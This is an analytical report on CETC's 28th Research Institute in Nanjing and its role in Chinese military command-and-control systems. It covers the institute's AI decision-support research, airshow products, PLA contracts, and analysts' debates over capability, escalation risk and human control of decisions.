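# CETC's 28th Research Institute: Chinese military command systems and AI decision support

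## The institute and its part in Chinese military command systems

CETC's 28th Research Institute is a Chinese state institute in Nanjing that develops command-and-control systems for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and air traffic systems for civil use. Its parent, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), is a state-owned defence electronics group that also controls about twenty listed companies, including the camera maker Hikvision. Analysts often call the institute the PLA's main developer of command systems, and the US government has restricted exports to it since December 2022. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journal papers, trade-show displays, purchase notices, company filings and government lists. These sources cover what the institute offers fairly well, but they give little information about what the PLA has bought and kept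 using.

### Names, history and organisation

The institute's formal title combines its number with a second name, Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Engineering. This title appears in the definitions section of the 2024 annual report (*2024年年度报告*, 2025) of Nanjing LES Information Technology (莱斯信息 for short), a listed company in the same group. OpenSanctions, a database that merges government watch lists, lists the institute under the names CETC 28, NRIEE, NIEE and Nanjing Institute of Electronic Engineering.

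The variants matter because another CETC institute in the same city has almost the same English name. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, or NRIET, is CETC's 14th institute and makes radars. NRIEE and NRIET differ by one letter, so a claim about "the Nanjing electronics institute" should be checked against the institute's number. Roughly, the 14th builds sensors, and the 28th builds the systems that turn sensor reports into a situational picture and orders.

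The documents closest to the 28th Institute, an old brochure and the LES filings, do not establish when it was founded or how many staff it has in total. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, dates the 14th Institute's founding to 24 April 1949, in a small two-storey red building with about a hundred staff.

Before CETC was founded in February 2002, numbered electronics institutes were under the Ministry of Electronics Industry. *China Electronics Corporation*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, places the 14th Research Institute and several others in a corporation subordinate to that ministry. The 14th now belongs to CETC. The 28th has the same kind of number and the same parent today, so it very probably followed the same path, but this report has no date or terms for its transfer.

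The earliest detailed evidence is a sales brochure that US Air Force translators translated into English. In it, the 28th Research Institute (1996) offered automated battle command systems for army divisions and group armies (the formation above the division), a coastal defence command system, and air traffic control for military and civil aviation. The institute also advertised hotel management software and a traffic-light system for central Nanjing, which it said had cut driving delays by 16%. The brochure also described laboratories for speech recognition and synthesis, systems simulation and image processing.

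The brochure's list of army functions includes "auxiliary decisions". This is most likely a literal rendering of the Chinese term that translators now give as "decision support", meaning software that assesses a situation or compares plans and leaves the choice to a commander. Another page advertises "computer-aided battlefield technology", which included knowledge bases and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). So the institute was marketing some version of decision support by the mid-1990s. The brochure gives little evidence of how well any of it worked, and its main outside endorsement is a military production quality certificate from 1990.

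A group company now operates alongside the institute. According to 莱斯信息's *2025年年度报告*, the listed firm's next annual report, its controlling shareholder is CETC LES Information System Co., which was founded on 23 April 2018 and holds 60.32% of the shares. CETC is the ultimate controller. The group company's registered business begins with electronic and command information systems and includes shelters, the transportable cabins that house field headquarters and their equipment, which also appeared in the 1990s brochure. Almost all CETC institutes have their own networks of subsidiaries and joint ventures, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Model Company*, and use them to sell research and arrange partnerships between the PLA, universities and electronics firms.

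The only leader named in the filings is Zhou Fei, the group company's legal representative. Zhou also chaired the listed company's board in May 2025, according to the record of that month's shareholders' meeting, 莱斯信息's *2024年年度股东大会决议公告* (2025). These company posts do not by themselves establish who directs the institute.

### What a command information system does

Command and control is the exercise of authority by a commander over assigned forces to carry out a mission. In practice, it is a cycle of ordinary tasks. For example, when a radar picks up an aircraft, the report travels over a network to a headquarters, where software merges it with other reports into a single track on a map. Planning tools show which missile batteries or fighters could respond. The commander chooses and issues an order, and the result comes back as a new report. The PLA calls the software, computers and networks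 used for these tasks a command information system.

Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, treats the term as comparable to the Western acronym C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (Dahm 2024, *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*). Engineers on both sides also share a model of the cycle, the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. 莱斯信息 defines the loop as a design concept for military command information systems and says its own civil products rest on the same combat theory. This partly explains why one institute would work on both battle command and air traffic.

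"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for warfare in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. It follows an "informationized" stage, in which the advantage came from digital networks and shared data. Kania traces the turn to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player and set off a debate among PLA strategists about machines and command. That August, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the top body of the armed forces, called for using AI in joint command decision-making, and national plans endorsed the aim from 2017. An informationized command system collects, transmits and displays information, while an intelligentized one would also interpret that information and propose what to do about it.

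### From separate systems to joint ones

The PLA began its first effort at what it then called command automation in 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the Second Artillery Force, which ran China's missiles. By Kania's account, the demonstration went well enough for the Central Military Commission to extend the work to the whole force in 1978. Systems reached units during the 1980s, though weak domestic computing and communications slowed progress. The Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo then showed Chinese planners what networked forces could do.

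By the end of the 1990s, the PLA had separate command systems that shared little information. An army headquarters and an air force headquarters might each have capable software but still be unable to share a common operational picture. In the early 2000s, the PLA worked on standards and joint datalinks, and began a program to build a single platform for the whole force. That program, the integrated command platform, is the best-documented case of how the PLA develops command software, and it casts doubt on the claim about the 28th institute.

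### Is it the main developer?

The first evidence for the claim is the institute's long public record in command systems, which few organisations can match in so narrow a field. It had division-level and group-army command systems in its catalogue by the mid-1990s and was still showing new command systems in 2024. It has published on military uses of large language models in a specialist journal on command information systems, and in 2018 it reportedly set up a joint laboratory with the search company Baidu on intelligent command and control. Kania writes, more broadly, that CETC has contributed to command systems for decades.

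Lan Yushi, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a prominent voice on command information systems, described them in a 2023 interview as a smart "brain" that multiplies the combat effectiveness of a force. Kania identifies Lan as a chief scientist of CETC, the parent group, which has dozens of institutes. That title does not confirm a post at the 28th, so Lan's prominence is not good evidence for the institute's primacy.

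By contrast, the General Staff Department's 61st Research Institute, a military body rather than a company or a CETC institute, led the development of the integrated command platform. *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* (Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs the platform's history from Chinese publications. The work began in 2003 and took six years. It was meant to give units of every service a shared computing environment where they could enter, store and read the same information. The 61st acted as a kind of prime contractor for more than 300 military units, research organisations and industrial institutes, with 8,000 people in all. Its staff worked through more than 1,000 requirements documents before development started. Military experts set the requirements, technical experts built to them, and test units checked the results.

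Among industrial partners, Pollpeter and colleagues single out CETC's 15th institute, the North China Institute of Computing Technology, as a likely major contributor. They do not name the 28th institute.

The study gives an unflattering account of industry's performance. The 61st's industrial partners resisted building the platform with domestic technology because they thought it impossible without substantial foreign help. A deputy commander of the Nanjing Military Region complained that the local electronics industry could not understand the military requirements, so researchers from the 61st had to guide it. The complaint probably covered the 28th, a Nanjing electronics institute with a long record in army command systems, but this is a guess, because the study does not report that the officer named any institute or company.

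The 28th's absence from the study carries some weight, though less than it might seem. The study is a five-page brief based on patchy public sources, and it acknowledges that the role of civilian industry is difficult to gauge. With three hundred organisations involved, the 28th could easily have taken part without being named. Chinese military sources also have an obvious reason to credit a military institute. The finding about the 61st is much firmer because it rests on who ran the program and was responsible for the outcome. Kania also places the platform under the General Staff's informatization department, to which the 61st belonged, but she cites the 2014 study for this, so her account does not confirm it independently.

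The program's chief designer, Wang Jianxin, decided in effect that everyone would build the system on one common foundation and each service would develop its own applications. The 61st therefore concentrated on the core functions, which had to be identical everywhere for the services to exchange data. The army, navy, air force and other branches each developed specialised software on top of that core, with their own targets and milestones, under the 61st's general guidance. This split kept the central task manageable and gave the services a reason to cooperate. Units worked with their own technical teams and with industry to fit the platform to their needs, whereas a weapons program would normally hand the finished design to a manufacturer.

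Under such an arrangement, the term "main developer" is ambiguous. A supplier could write most of one service's applications without working on the core. It could also build the vehicles, consoles and shelters for half the army's headquarters without having any say over the data standards that connect them. The 61st was the lead developer of the joint core in the one period for which outsiders have information. No public tally shows which supplier provided applications to which service. Judging by what its old catalogue offered, the 28th is a natural candidate for a large share of the army's applications.

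Other military institutes also worked in the field. The General Staff's 63rd institute, also in Nanjing, published *Analysis of complex EME(electromagnetic environment) adaptive needs for the new generation military* (2012), on how the PLA's new-generation command information system should cope with jamming and crowded radio spectrum. Pollpeter and colleagues suggest that integrated command systems may be the 61st's responsibility, much as SPAWAR, a US Navy command, acted as that service's systems integrator, but they leave the question open. The evidence supports calling the 28th a leading industrial developer of command systems, but not the main developer.

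### The division of work since 2016

In early 2016 the PLA replaced its military regions with theater commands, standing joint headquarters that would run a war in their area. The new commands needed joint software immediately. Pollpeter and colleagues had called the integrated command platform the first Chinese system capable of true interoperability between services, while noting complaints about database mergers and a shortage of specialised software. Yet Yin Lu, the senior colonel who led development of the Central Theater Command's joint combat information system, recalled that in 2016 the services' networks were still independent and incompatible (Zhao 2018, *Tech-savvy woman praised as a military innovator*, a profile in the state newspaper China Daily). This suggests that the platform had not delivered that interoperability in practice.

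The profile is publicity, which tends to credit a single person, but the work it describes resembles the earlier program. A uniformed engineer and her team designed the layer that connected the army, navy, air force and Strategic Support Force platforms to one another and to the Central Military Commission. Zhao mentions no CETC institute. Contractors may well have written much of the code, but the military side again received the credit for integration.

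The organisation above that layer changed in April 2024, when the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force and elevated its communications base into a new Information Support Force directly under the Central Military Commission. Kania thinks the new force probably exists to advance the "network information systems" on which joint command depends, and expects it to lead the adoption of new technology in them. At the founding ceremony, Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission, called for those systems to be built and used in a coordinated way. This suggests a stronger central military customer, which may set the architecture as the 61st once did. Nobody has publicly documented which institutes now write the shared core, or on what terms.

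The 28th Research Institute has been developing systems for joint command. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, seven months after the Information Support Force was created, the institute displayed what it called a multi-domain joint combat command and control system, designed for commanders of several services at once. Such a display is an offer to customers, and Kania, who describes it, does not indicate that the Information Support Force or any theater command had adopted the system.

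## Research and products for AI decision support

According to Kania's summary of the Chinese coverage, the joint command system at the 2024 airshow was promoted as offering commanders "intelligent" help. That could mean any of six jobs: merging reports, assessing the situation, generating plans, comparing those plans by simulation, issuing tasks or monitoring the results. Each job requires a different kind of AI, so a system that does one well may be useless for another.

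### The steps from report to order

The software first merges reports from different sensors. A radar track, a radio intercept and a drone photograph may all come from one ship, or from three, and the software has to determine which. The classic statistical method predicts where each known object should be by now, then matches every new report to the closest prediction, allowing for the usual error of the sensor that sent it. Neural networks help earlier in the process by picking objects out of images and classifying radio signals. The PLA requested data fusion algorithms alongside decision support in purchase notices from 2023 and 2024, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the software counts one ship twice when merging reports, every later tool will use the wrong count.

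Assessment means working out what the tracked objects are doing. Three ships that turn toward a strait together might be starting an exercise or a landing. Expert systems once handled such questions, and researchers now propose language models. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *基于大模型的态势认知智能体*, designed an agent for this task, which is a program that works toward a goal over several steps and uses feedback. It has parts for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. For its long-term memory they discuss language models, multimodal models (which also take in images) and models for long sequences of data. This is PLA research rather than the institute's own, since the team worked at the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou. The paper presents an architecture and not a tested product.

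A program can generate plans by searching a library for an old plan that fits the new situation. This is fast, and an officer can check where the plan came from, but it fails when the library holds nothing similar. A program can instead use reinforcement learning, playing a simulated opponent many thousands of times and keeping what works. This method copes better with surprises but needs a great deal of computing and a simulator realistic enough to learn from. Language models can draft a plan directly from a written order. Their mistakes read as fluently as their good advice, and Kania warns that such errors are hard to detect without careful validation.

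Simulation then lets a staff compare the candidate plans. The software runs each plan many times with different weather, losses and enemy choices, and shows the spread of outcomes as well as the average. AI can play the enemy in these runs or replace slow physical calculations. Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, find that current combat models lag in understanding the situation and that their physical models do not update. They propose using a digital twin instead, a simulation that takes in live data and corrects itself as the real thing changes. If a real bridge is destroyed, the simulated one should be too, so that the staff compares plans under current conditions.

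Once the commander has chosen a plan, someone has to turn it into orders. Part of this work is assigning sensors and weapons to targets, which standard optimisation handles. Another part is converting written instructions into command codes. Zhang, Chen and Li (2024) do this in *Method for Code Command Modeling Based on Natural Language Processing* by combining dependency parsing, which works out which words in a sentence belong together, with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In "observe the bridge and withdraw at dawn", for example, the parser has to attach "at dawn" to the right verb. The researchers tested a prototype and reported that it made command and control more efficient and accurate.

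In monitoring, the last stage of the cycle, software compares incoming reports with the plan's predictions and flags a unit that is late or a target that is still moving. It can also monitor the command network itself. Classifiers suit this work because they only have to decide whether something is normal. In 2024 the journal that later published Xiong and Li ran a paper on monitoring a C4ISR system with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples. One difficulty is that a working network produces few failures to learn from.

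### Two sensors and two contacts

A small example, which is not the institute's method, shows how an optimiser can both help and mislead. Two sensors, A and B, can each look at one of two contacts. The numbers are the chances that each sensor will detect each contact.

| | Contact 1 | Contact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sensor B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An operator in a hurry might take the best single match first, sending A to contact 1 and leaving B with contact 2, for 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 expected detections. An optimiser compares the totals for both assignments and sends A to contact 2 and B to contact 1, for 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Switching lowers A's expected detections by only 0.1 and raises B's by 0.5, but the hurried operator misses this by assigning A before considering B.

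With two sensors and two contacts, anyone can check both arrangements by hand. Ten sensors and ten contacts allow 3,628,800 arrangements, so software becomes useful. Well-known algorithms can find the best arrangement without trying them all or using machine learning, and AI would mostly supply the probabilities.

Now suppose A's true chance on contact 2 is only 0.3, perhaps because of jamming or because nobody tested the sensor against that type of aircraft. The "best" plan then yields 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0. The simple plan doesn't rely on that estimate, so it still yields 1.1, and it is the better plan whenever A's true chance is below 0.4. The optimiser's arithmetic was correct both times, but its advice depended on the estimate, so an enemy who understood this would try to make the estimate wrong.

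Even with correct data, a commander has to judge how much each contact matters. The sum treats the two contacts as equally important, but if contact 1 is a missile heading for a port and matters more than three times as much as contact 2, the simple plan is better even on the original numbers.

Monitoring can catch a bad estimate if someone records how often the sensor misses. A sensor with a true 0.8 chance of detection would miss on five independent looks in a row about once in 3,000 tries, compared with about once in six if the true chance were 0.3. Five straight misses would therefore be strong evidence that the database is wrong, though a fast battle may not leave time for five looks.

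### The Baidu laboratory and the airshow systems

The institute's best-documented step toward AI is its joint laboratory with Baidu. OZY's *China's 'Civil-Military Fusion' Has Washington Worried* (2018) describes Mao Yongqing, then the institute's head, and Yin Shiming, Baidu's vice president for cloud computing, unveiling the laboratory's plaque in Nanjing in early 2018. The partners intended it to bring big data, AI and cloud computing into command information systems. Mao praised the deal as an example of military-civil fusion, the state policy of sharing private firms' technology with the armed forces. Yin wanted the two sides to "link up computing, data and logic resources" and advance the use of AI in defence.

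Baidu would presumably supply the machine learning, and the institute its knowledge of what a headquarters needs. Kania and OZY record the laboratory's founding but no budget, staff or finished system, so the laboratory is good evidence of what the institute wanted in 2018 but only weak evidence of what it has now.

When the Pentagon put Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, Baidu (2026) replied that it was neither a military company nor a military-civil fusion contributor to the defence industry. That could be accurate today if the laboratory closed or never did much, but as a description of 2018 it is hard to reconcile with Yin's speech.

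It is harder to tie particular products to the institute. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2018, CETC displayed an "intelligentized operations mission system" that could reportedly learn independently and sum up combat experience. Kania attributes it to CETC as a whole and does not name an institute. That description might fit a program that trains itself against a simulated enemy, or one that writes after-action reports. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the system's task, its opponent and how it was scored.

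In 2021 CETC showed another range, which it called a military network information system. It covered seven areas, including joint intelligence processing, all-domain command and control, and unmanned combat, according to Huanqiu's *中国电科推出军民用网信体系,突出整体解决方案输出能力* (2021). The coverage again credits the group as a whole. It also describes the range as export products and services. Airshow displays therefore call for caution, because a foreign customer may get something quite different from what the PLA gets.

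Of the airshow products discussed here, only the 2024 multi-domain system carries the institute's own name. Kania says it can integrate and process intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources and assist commanders. The processing is clearly part of the merging step, but "assist" could mean that the system proposes and tests plans for commanders or only that it gives them a better map.

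Coverage of that airshow also mentioned CETC's "Boundless 2.0" (无界2.0), which fuses intelligence from several sources for command and control and is supposed to speed up responses to fleeting targets. Kania attributes it only to CETC. It resembles the 28th institute's work, but other CETC institutes have the relevant skills, including the 15th, the likely contributor to the integrated command platform. Boundless 2.0 therefore can't be credited to the 28th institute unless a source names it as the maker.

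At the same show, the state-owned arms maker Norinco played a video that followed its Intelligent Precision Strike System through a PLA exercise. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, the system sent out drones, modelled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. Software did nearly all of this by itself, and humans gave the command to fire. The video is advertising, so it shows the system at its best, but it covers most of the steps from report to order in far more detail than the public description of the institute's system. The institute may be more discreet. Kania thinks Chinese work in this field almost certainly goes beyond what companies display.

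### The institute's journal

The institute's research is easier to follow than its products, partly because it publishes a journal, *Command Information Systems and Technology*. Judging by its volume numbers, the journal began in 2010, and it had at least six issues in 2024. It publishes work by both the institute's staff and outsiders, including Zhang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Tracking and Communication Technology, whose order-translating prototype appeared there. Attributing a paper to the institute therefore requires checking each author's affiliation.

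In the journal's sixth issue of 2024, a study by two institute authors directly follows one from the National Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering, which Kania identifies as a PLA laboratory. The journal lets industrial engineers and military researchers compare designs, but publishing in the same issue does not show that they worked on a joint project.

There is less evidence of joint work with PLA universities. The clearest university collaboration in Kania's references appeared in a different periodical, the *Journal of Command and Control*. Sun Yi and four co-authors described a command process in which several language-model agents work in nested loops. They were affiliated with the PLA's 63rd institute, the National University of Defense Technology, the Army Engineering University and the National Defense University, but not with the 28th institute.

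Chinese defence journals have confusingly similar names. *Command Control & Simulation*, which published Sun and colleagues, belongs to the 716th Research Institute, part of the shipbuilding industry. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing a paper in that journal, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including Baidu's. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day, a loss of about HK$36 billion. In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), the newsletter Pekingnology objected that the paper was vague and badly written, contained no experiment on Baidu's model and established no link with the PLA. Whoever is right about the PLA link, a paper's appearance in a journal on military subjects does not show that the system it describes exists.

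### Designs and tests

Sun Xuyun and Yao Wei, both of the 28th institute, wrote the 2024 paper on large language models for intelligentized operations. Kania cites it as part of a growing interest in "military large language models", which might speed up the OODA loop. A model could summarise reports in the observe stage, explain them in the orient stage, draft options in the decide stage and write orders in the act stage. Each use would need its own test, because a model that summarises well may still plan badly.

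The neighbouring paper from the PLA laboratory, by Li Xiaodong, Liu Xiaoyi and Wang Xinpeng, concerns command agents that use a "chain of thought", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, it might list the threats, the available units and the constraints before recommending a move. An officer can check these steps, but they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so a sensible-looking chain can accompany a poor recommendation. Li, Liu and Wang call their paper an "application conception", and Sun and Yao call theirs an "exploration". Both terms suggest proposals, and Kania reports no trial of either.

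Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) address the simulation step in *Research on digital twin for command and control system*. Engineers already build digital twins of aircraft that model shape, materials and the spread of damage. A command system is harder to copy because it consists mostly of software and people. Its twin would have to model programs, communications links and commanders' behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose a maturity model, a sequence of stages through which such twins could develop. They identify the main obstacles as the twin's reliability, the initiative of the humans in it, the links between systems, and keeping the virtual and real versions synchronised.

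Human initiative looks like the hardest of these, because a good commander sometimes does what nobody expects, and a twin trained on past behaviour will tend to miss it. Chen and colleagues present their model as a reference for builders and list the technologies still to be developed, from modelling command behaviour to automated evaluation, but they do not report a working twin.

Chen and Lu are probably connected to the institute, but this is not certain. Chen specialises in the overall design of command information systems, and Lu co-wrote an article on digital twins for the institute's journal in 2021. The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues also cites two earlier articles in that journal, one on a simulation method for predicting battlefield behaviour (2019) and one on a digital twin for command decisions (2022). Zhou Fang and Ding Ran co-wrote both. The idea was therefore at least six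 years old by 2025, when Chen and colleagues were still defining its stages of development.

Cao, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Study on the Architecture of New Generation Resilience Combat System*, all give the 28th institute as their address. They assume that physical attack or cyberattack will disable some nodes of a command information system, and they design an architecture meant to keep working anyway. They describe the result as basic ideas for building a resilient force, so this too is only a design. It bears directly on decision support because a planning tool that depends on one central server stops working if that server is destroyed.

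Work from 2026 continues in the same direction, but the clearest example probably comes from outside the institute. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2026) proposes putting a language model on top of a "data middle platform", a shared layer that gathers data from separate databases and passes it to applications. It sets out an architecture, a way to build a model specialised in command and control, and methods for four types of application. Its corresponding author is Cui Xiaolong. A researcher of the same name co-wrote *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen et al., 2024), a paper written entirely by researchers at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force.

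Qiu and colleagues include sample answers from their model. When asked how many stages there are in a commander's decision, the model begins with analysing the opponent, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. This is a reasonable account of staff procedure. It shows that the model can repeat the manual, which is much easier than applying it to a confused situation with many reports missing.

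Chen and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2024 and waited fourteen months for publication, and Qiu and colleagues waited sixteen. Language models improved a great deal in that time, so even a newly published design may be based on models that its authors would no longer choose.

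## What analysts conclude about capability and escalation

Analysts mostly agree that the PLA wants AI in its command systems, but they disagree about how well it works and whether it would make a crisis more dangerous. Very little of this debate mentions the 28th institute by name, and conclusions about the PLA or CETC may not apply to it.

### The case for rapid progress

Kania makes the strongest case that Chinese command systems are advancing quickly, based on organisation as much as software. The theater commands already work in peacetime much as they would in war, so officers can practise with the same arrangements. The PLA also holds exercises around Taiwan that increasingly resemble rehearsals. Underground fibre-optic cables, satellites and short-wave radio carry command communications. Kania thinks the PLA has built more resilience and redundancy into its systems than the US and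 NATO models it studied.

AI would speed up command by removing delays between steps. For example, a satellite that analyses its own images can send down a ship's position instead of a large picture that someone on the ground has to search. Language models could then summarise the reports and draft options. If each step took minutes instead of hours, a Chinese commander could act while an opponent was still working out what had happened.

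The PLA has also tried to improve its officers' command skills. In 2015 its leaders began to complain of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. The PLA then introduced more realistic training against specialised opposing forces. PLA commentators still say the problem is not fully solved, but Kania argues that outsiders should not dismiss a decade of progress.

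All this is stronger evidence of effort than of results. Kania cites no trial comparing headquarters with and without AI, and acknowledges that the full extent of progress is hard to judge from public information. War Skull, a wargaming AI developed by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology rather than the 28th Institute, is a typical case. Kania lists it among systems that have reportedly moved from wargames towards operational use. However, Defense One (2025) says that the second generation, launched in 2020, can adapt to different opponents but is of uncertain value in real combat because complex situations are so unpredictable.

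### The obstacles Chinese experts describe

Chinese specialists are often less confident in China's military AI than foreign observers are. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16. Most of the experts believed the United States was ahead.

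Good training data is a basic problem. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy still wrote some of its records on paper and seldom digitised them. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so its engineers train systems on data from exercises and simulations, which may not resemble the next war. Even real combat would not fully solve this, because the labels on the data would be unreliable. After a confused battle with an enemy trying to deceive, nobody can be sure what each sensor detected.

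Testing is hard for a similar reason, because no test programme can cover every situation an autonomous system might meet. Several authors also complained that the PLA lacked common testing standards, and some that it lacked common data standards. Drones also produce more video than military links can carry, and some experts wrote that it was often impossible to send information from even a single platform to a processing centre in real time. This would undercut much of the speed Kania describes, because planning tools can't use data until they receive it.

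Many of the authors doubted that commanders would trust a system enough to accept recommendations it could not explain. They also worried about adversarial samples, inputs that an enemy designs to make a model err.

These criticisms deserve weight because the authors were writing for colleagues in a system that does not reward open criticism of the PLA. But Bresnick's method probably makes the obstacles look somewhat larger than they are. Bresnick treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weaknesses, which is reasonable under censorship but will sometimes be wrong. The search terms paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so the sample favours authors already concerned with danger and may miss ordinary papers on command software. Some authors also would not have known about classified work.

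Later models have also made some of the complaints outdated, including the claims that AI cannot handle abstract concepts or reason beyond calculation. The sample ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared. The problems with networks and combat data depend less on model quality, because a better language model does not add radio bandwidth or supply records of a war that China has not fought.

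### How automated advice could worsen a crisis

CSET's researchers argue that overreliance on decision support could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Most of the Chinese scholars Bresnick cites also thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, the condition in which neither side sees much to gain from striking first. The concern applies to any country with such systems, including the United States, Israel and Ukraine.

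Suppose software watching foreign naval movements flags 95% of real attack preparations and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary exercises. If one movement in a hundred is a real preparation, about five out of six warnings will be false. An officer who has heard that the system is "95% accurate" may still treat each warning as nearly certain. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

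Suppose the officer responds by sending ships. The other side's software flags the movement, and that side sends ships too. Each step looks sensible to the people taking it, but the first officer then receives a second warning that seems to confirm the first, even though it results from the officer's own decision.

Kania describes a slower version of the problem, which PLA writers call the "cocoon room effect". A learning algorithm tracks what a commander looks at and supplies more of the same, so the commander's picture of the battle gradually narrows. Kania adds that each side has an incentive to poison the other's data or exploit flaws in its models, and that doing so could itself be escalatory.

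Diplomatic signals could also be misread. The PLA has asked for systems that analyze news, social media and business data to predict political tensions and unrest. If Chinese leaders came to rely on them, software might process an American warning before any official saw it. If Washington sent one ship instead of five to show restraint, the software might record only another hostile deployment. CSET's researchers therefore think the United States may need new ways of signalling to China.

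The software might also lower the risk of escalation. Human staffs misread exercises too, and better merging of reports should reduce false alarms. Software that drafts a plan in five minutes instead of an hour saves the commander 55 minutes. The commander could use that time to think or could strike sooner, and Chinese writers on military AI tend to value the speed. Wargames would be the best available test. Researchers could give the same crisis to staffs with and without the software, plant some errors in the advice, and compare how often each group escalated and how many errors it caught.

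### Whether the PLA has these systems in service

Purchase records are better evidence of this than airshow displays or journal papers, because they come from the customer. For its 2026 study, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found them with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves.

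The requests for decision support ranged from forecasting world events to controlling units in battle. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a system to help operational commanders plan their response to major events. Requests on targeting mostly concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes and expected some to fail.

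CSET's researchers could not tell whether any of the requests led to a working product that the PLA adopted. They had no classified documents and did not count requests by task. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check CSET's interpretation. The study names neither CETC nor the institute. The PLA published these requests partly to reach companies it had not worked with before, so they probably reveal less about what the PLA orders from an established supplier like the institute.

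An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), does name the institute. The study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned group, and the institute won five. The study describes two of the institute's contracts, one worth $5.1 million for an information system to gather and use big data, and one worth $1.5 million for supporting modules for a big data application. The larger contract was worth about seven times the average for a state-owned company in the study.

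The two contracts are the firmest public evidence that the PLA buys AI-related work from the institute. They are weaker evidence about decision support, because the researchers' definition of "AI-related" includes data collection and processing, and neither contract's title mentions command or decisions. Both seem to involve merging reports more than proposing plans. A contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System" went instead to iFlytek Digital, a firm with close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. On its website, the institute calls itself China's "first command automation system research institute" and advertises products for data fusion and for assisting military decisions. McFaul and colleagues find that the institute's contracts closely match the main products on the site, but they do not say which product either of the two contracts paid for.

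Older records give a similar picture. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 public AI contracts from 2020, of which only 15 concerned command and control. In the few cases with enough detail to judge, the software seemed to support human decisions rather than replace them. For example, the army bought a decision-making model for battalion and company command from 4Paradigm, a commercial AI firm. The researchers thought the most significant command projects were probably classified.

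CETC won four contracts in that sample and 90 in the later one. The later study covered two years instead of eight months and used different methods to find contracts, so the difference does not mean that CETC's AI business grew more than twentyfold.

The purchase records support Kania's view that the PLA is spending money on these tools, and they are consistent with Bresnick's view that it is still experimenting. They do not show that the institute's 2024 multi-domain command system is in service. A maintenance or upgrade contract naming that system would be strong evidence that it is, because a unit has little reason to maintain software it doesn't use. A report of an exercise in which a named headquarters used the system would also help, especially if it described failures.

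### Who decides

The PLA's official position is that a human commander has the final say when it uses AI in operations. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's official newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles taking this position grew from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given is that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

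Much of the increase reflects growing interest in AI. The newspaper's AI coverage rose from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same period, so the assertion's frequency rose from roughly five to six per hundred AI articles. Still, the PLA has not dropped the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown. Lim treats the articles as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of what its officers privately believe.

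Lim argues that Xi Jinping is now testing that commitment. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remains, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. This weakens the rule that experienced commanders must decide, because the army has fewer of them left. Lim thinks Xi is both purging commanders and turning to AI because he wants control of an army whose competence he does not fully trust.

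CSET's researchers also connect distrust with automation, writing that the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is plausible, but distrust could have other effects. A leader who doubts his generals might want software that shows him everything they see and do, which would move decisions up to a more senior human. He might also distrust the program and the engineers who built it. The purges and the growth of military AI have coincided, but that alone doesn't show that one is causing the other.

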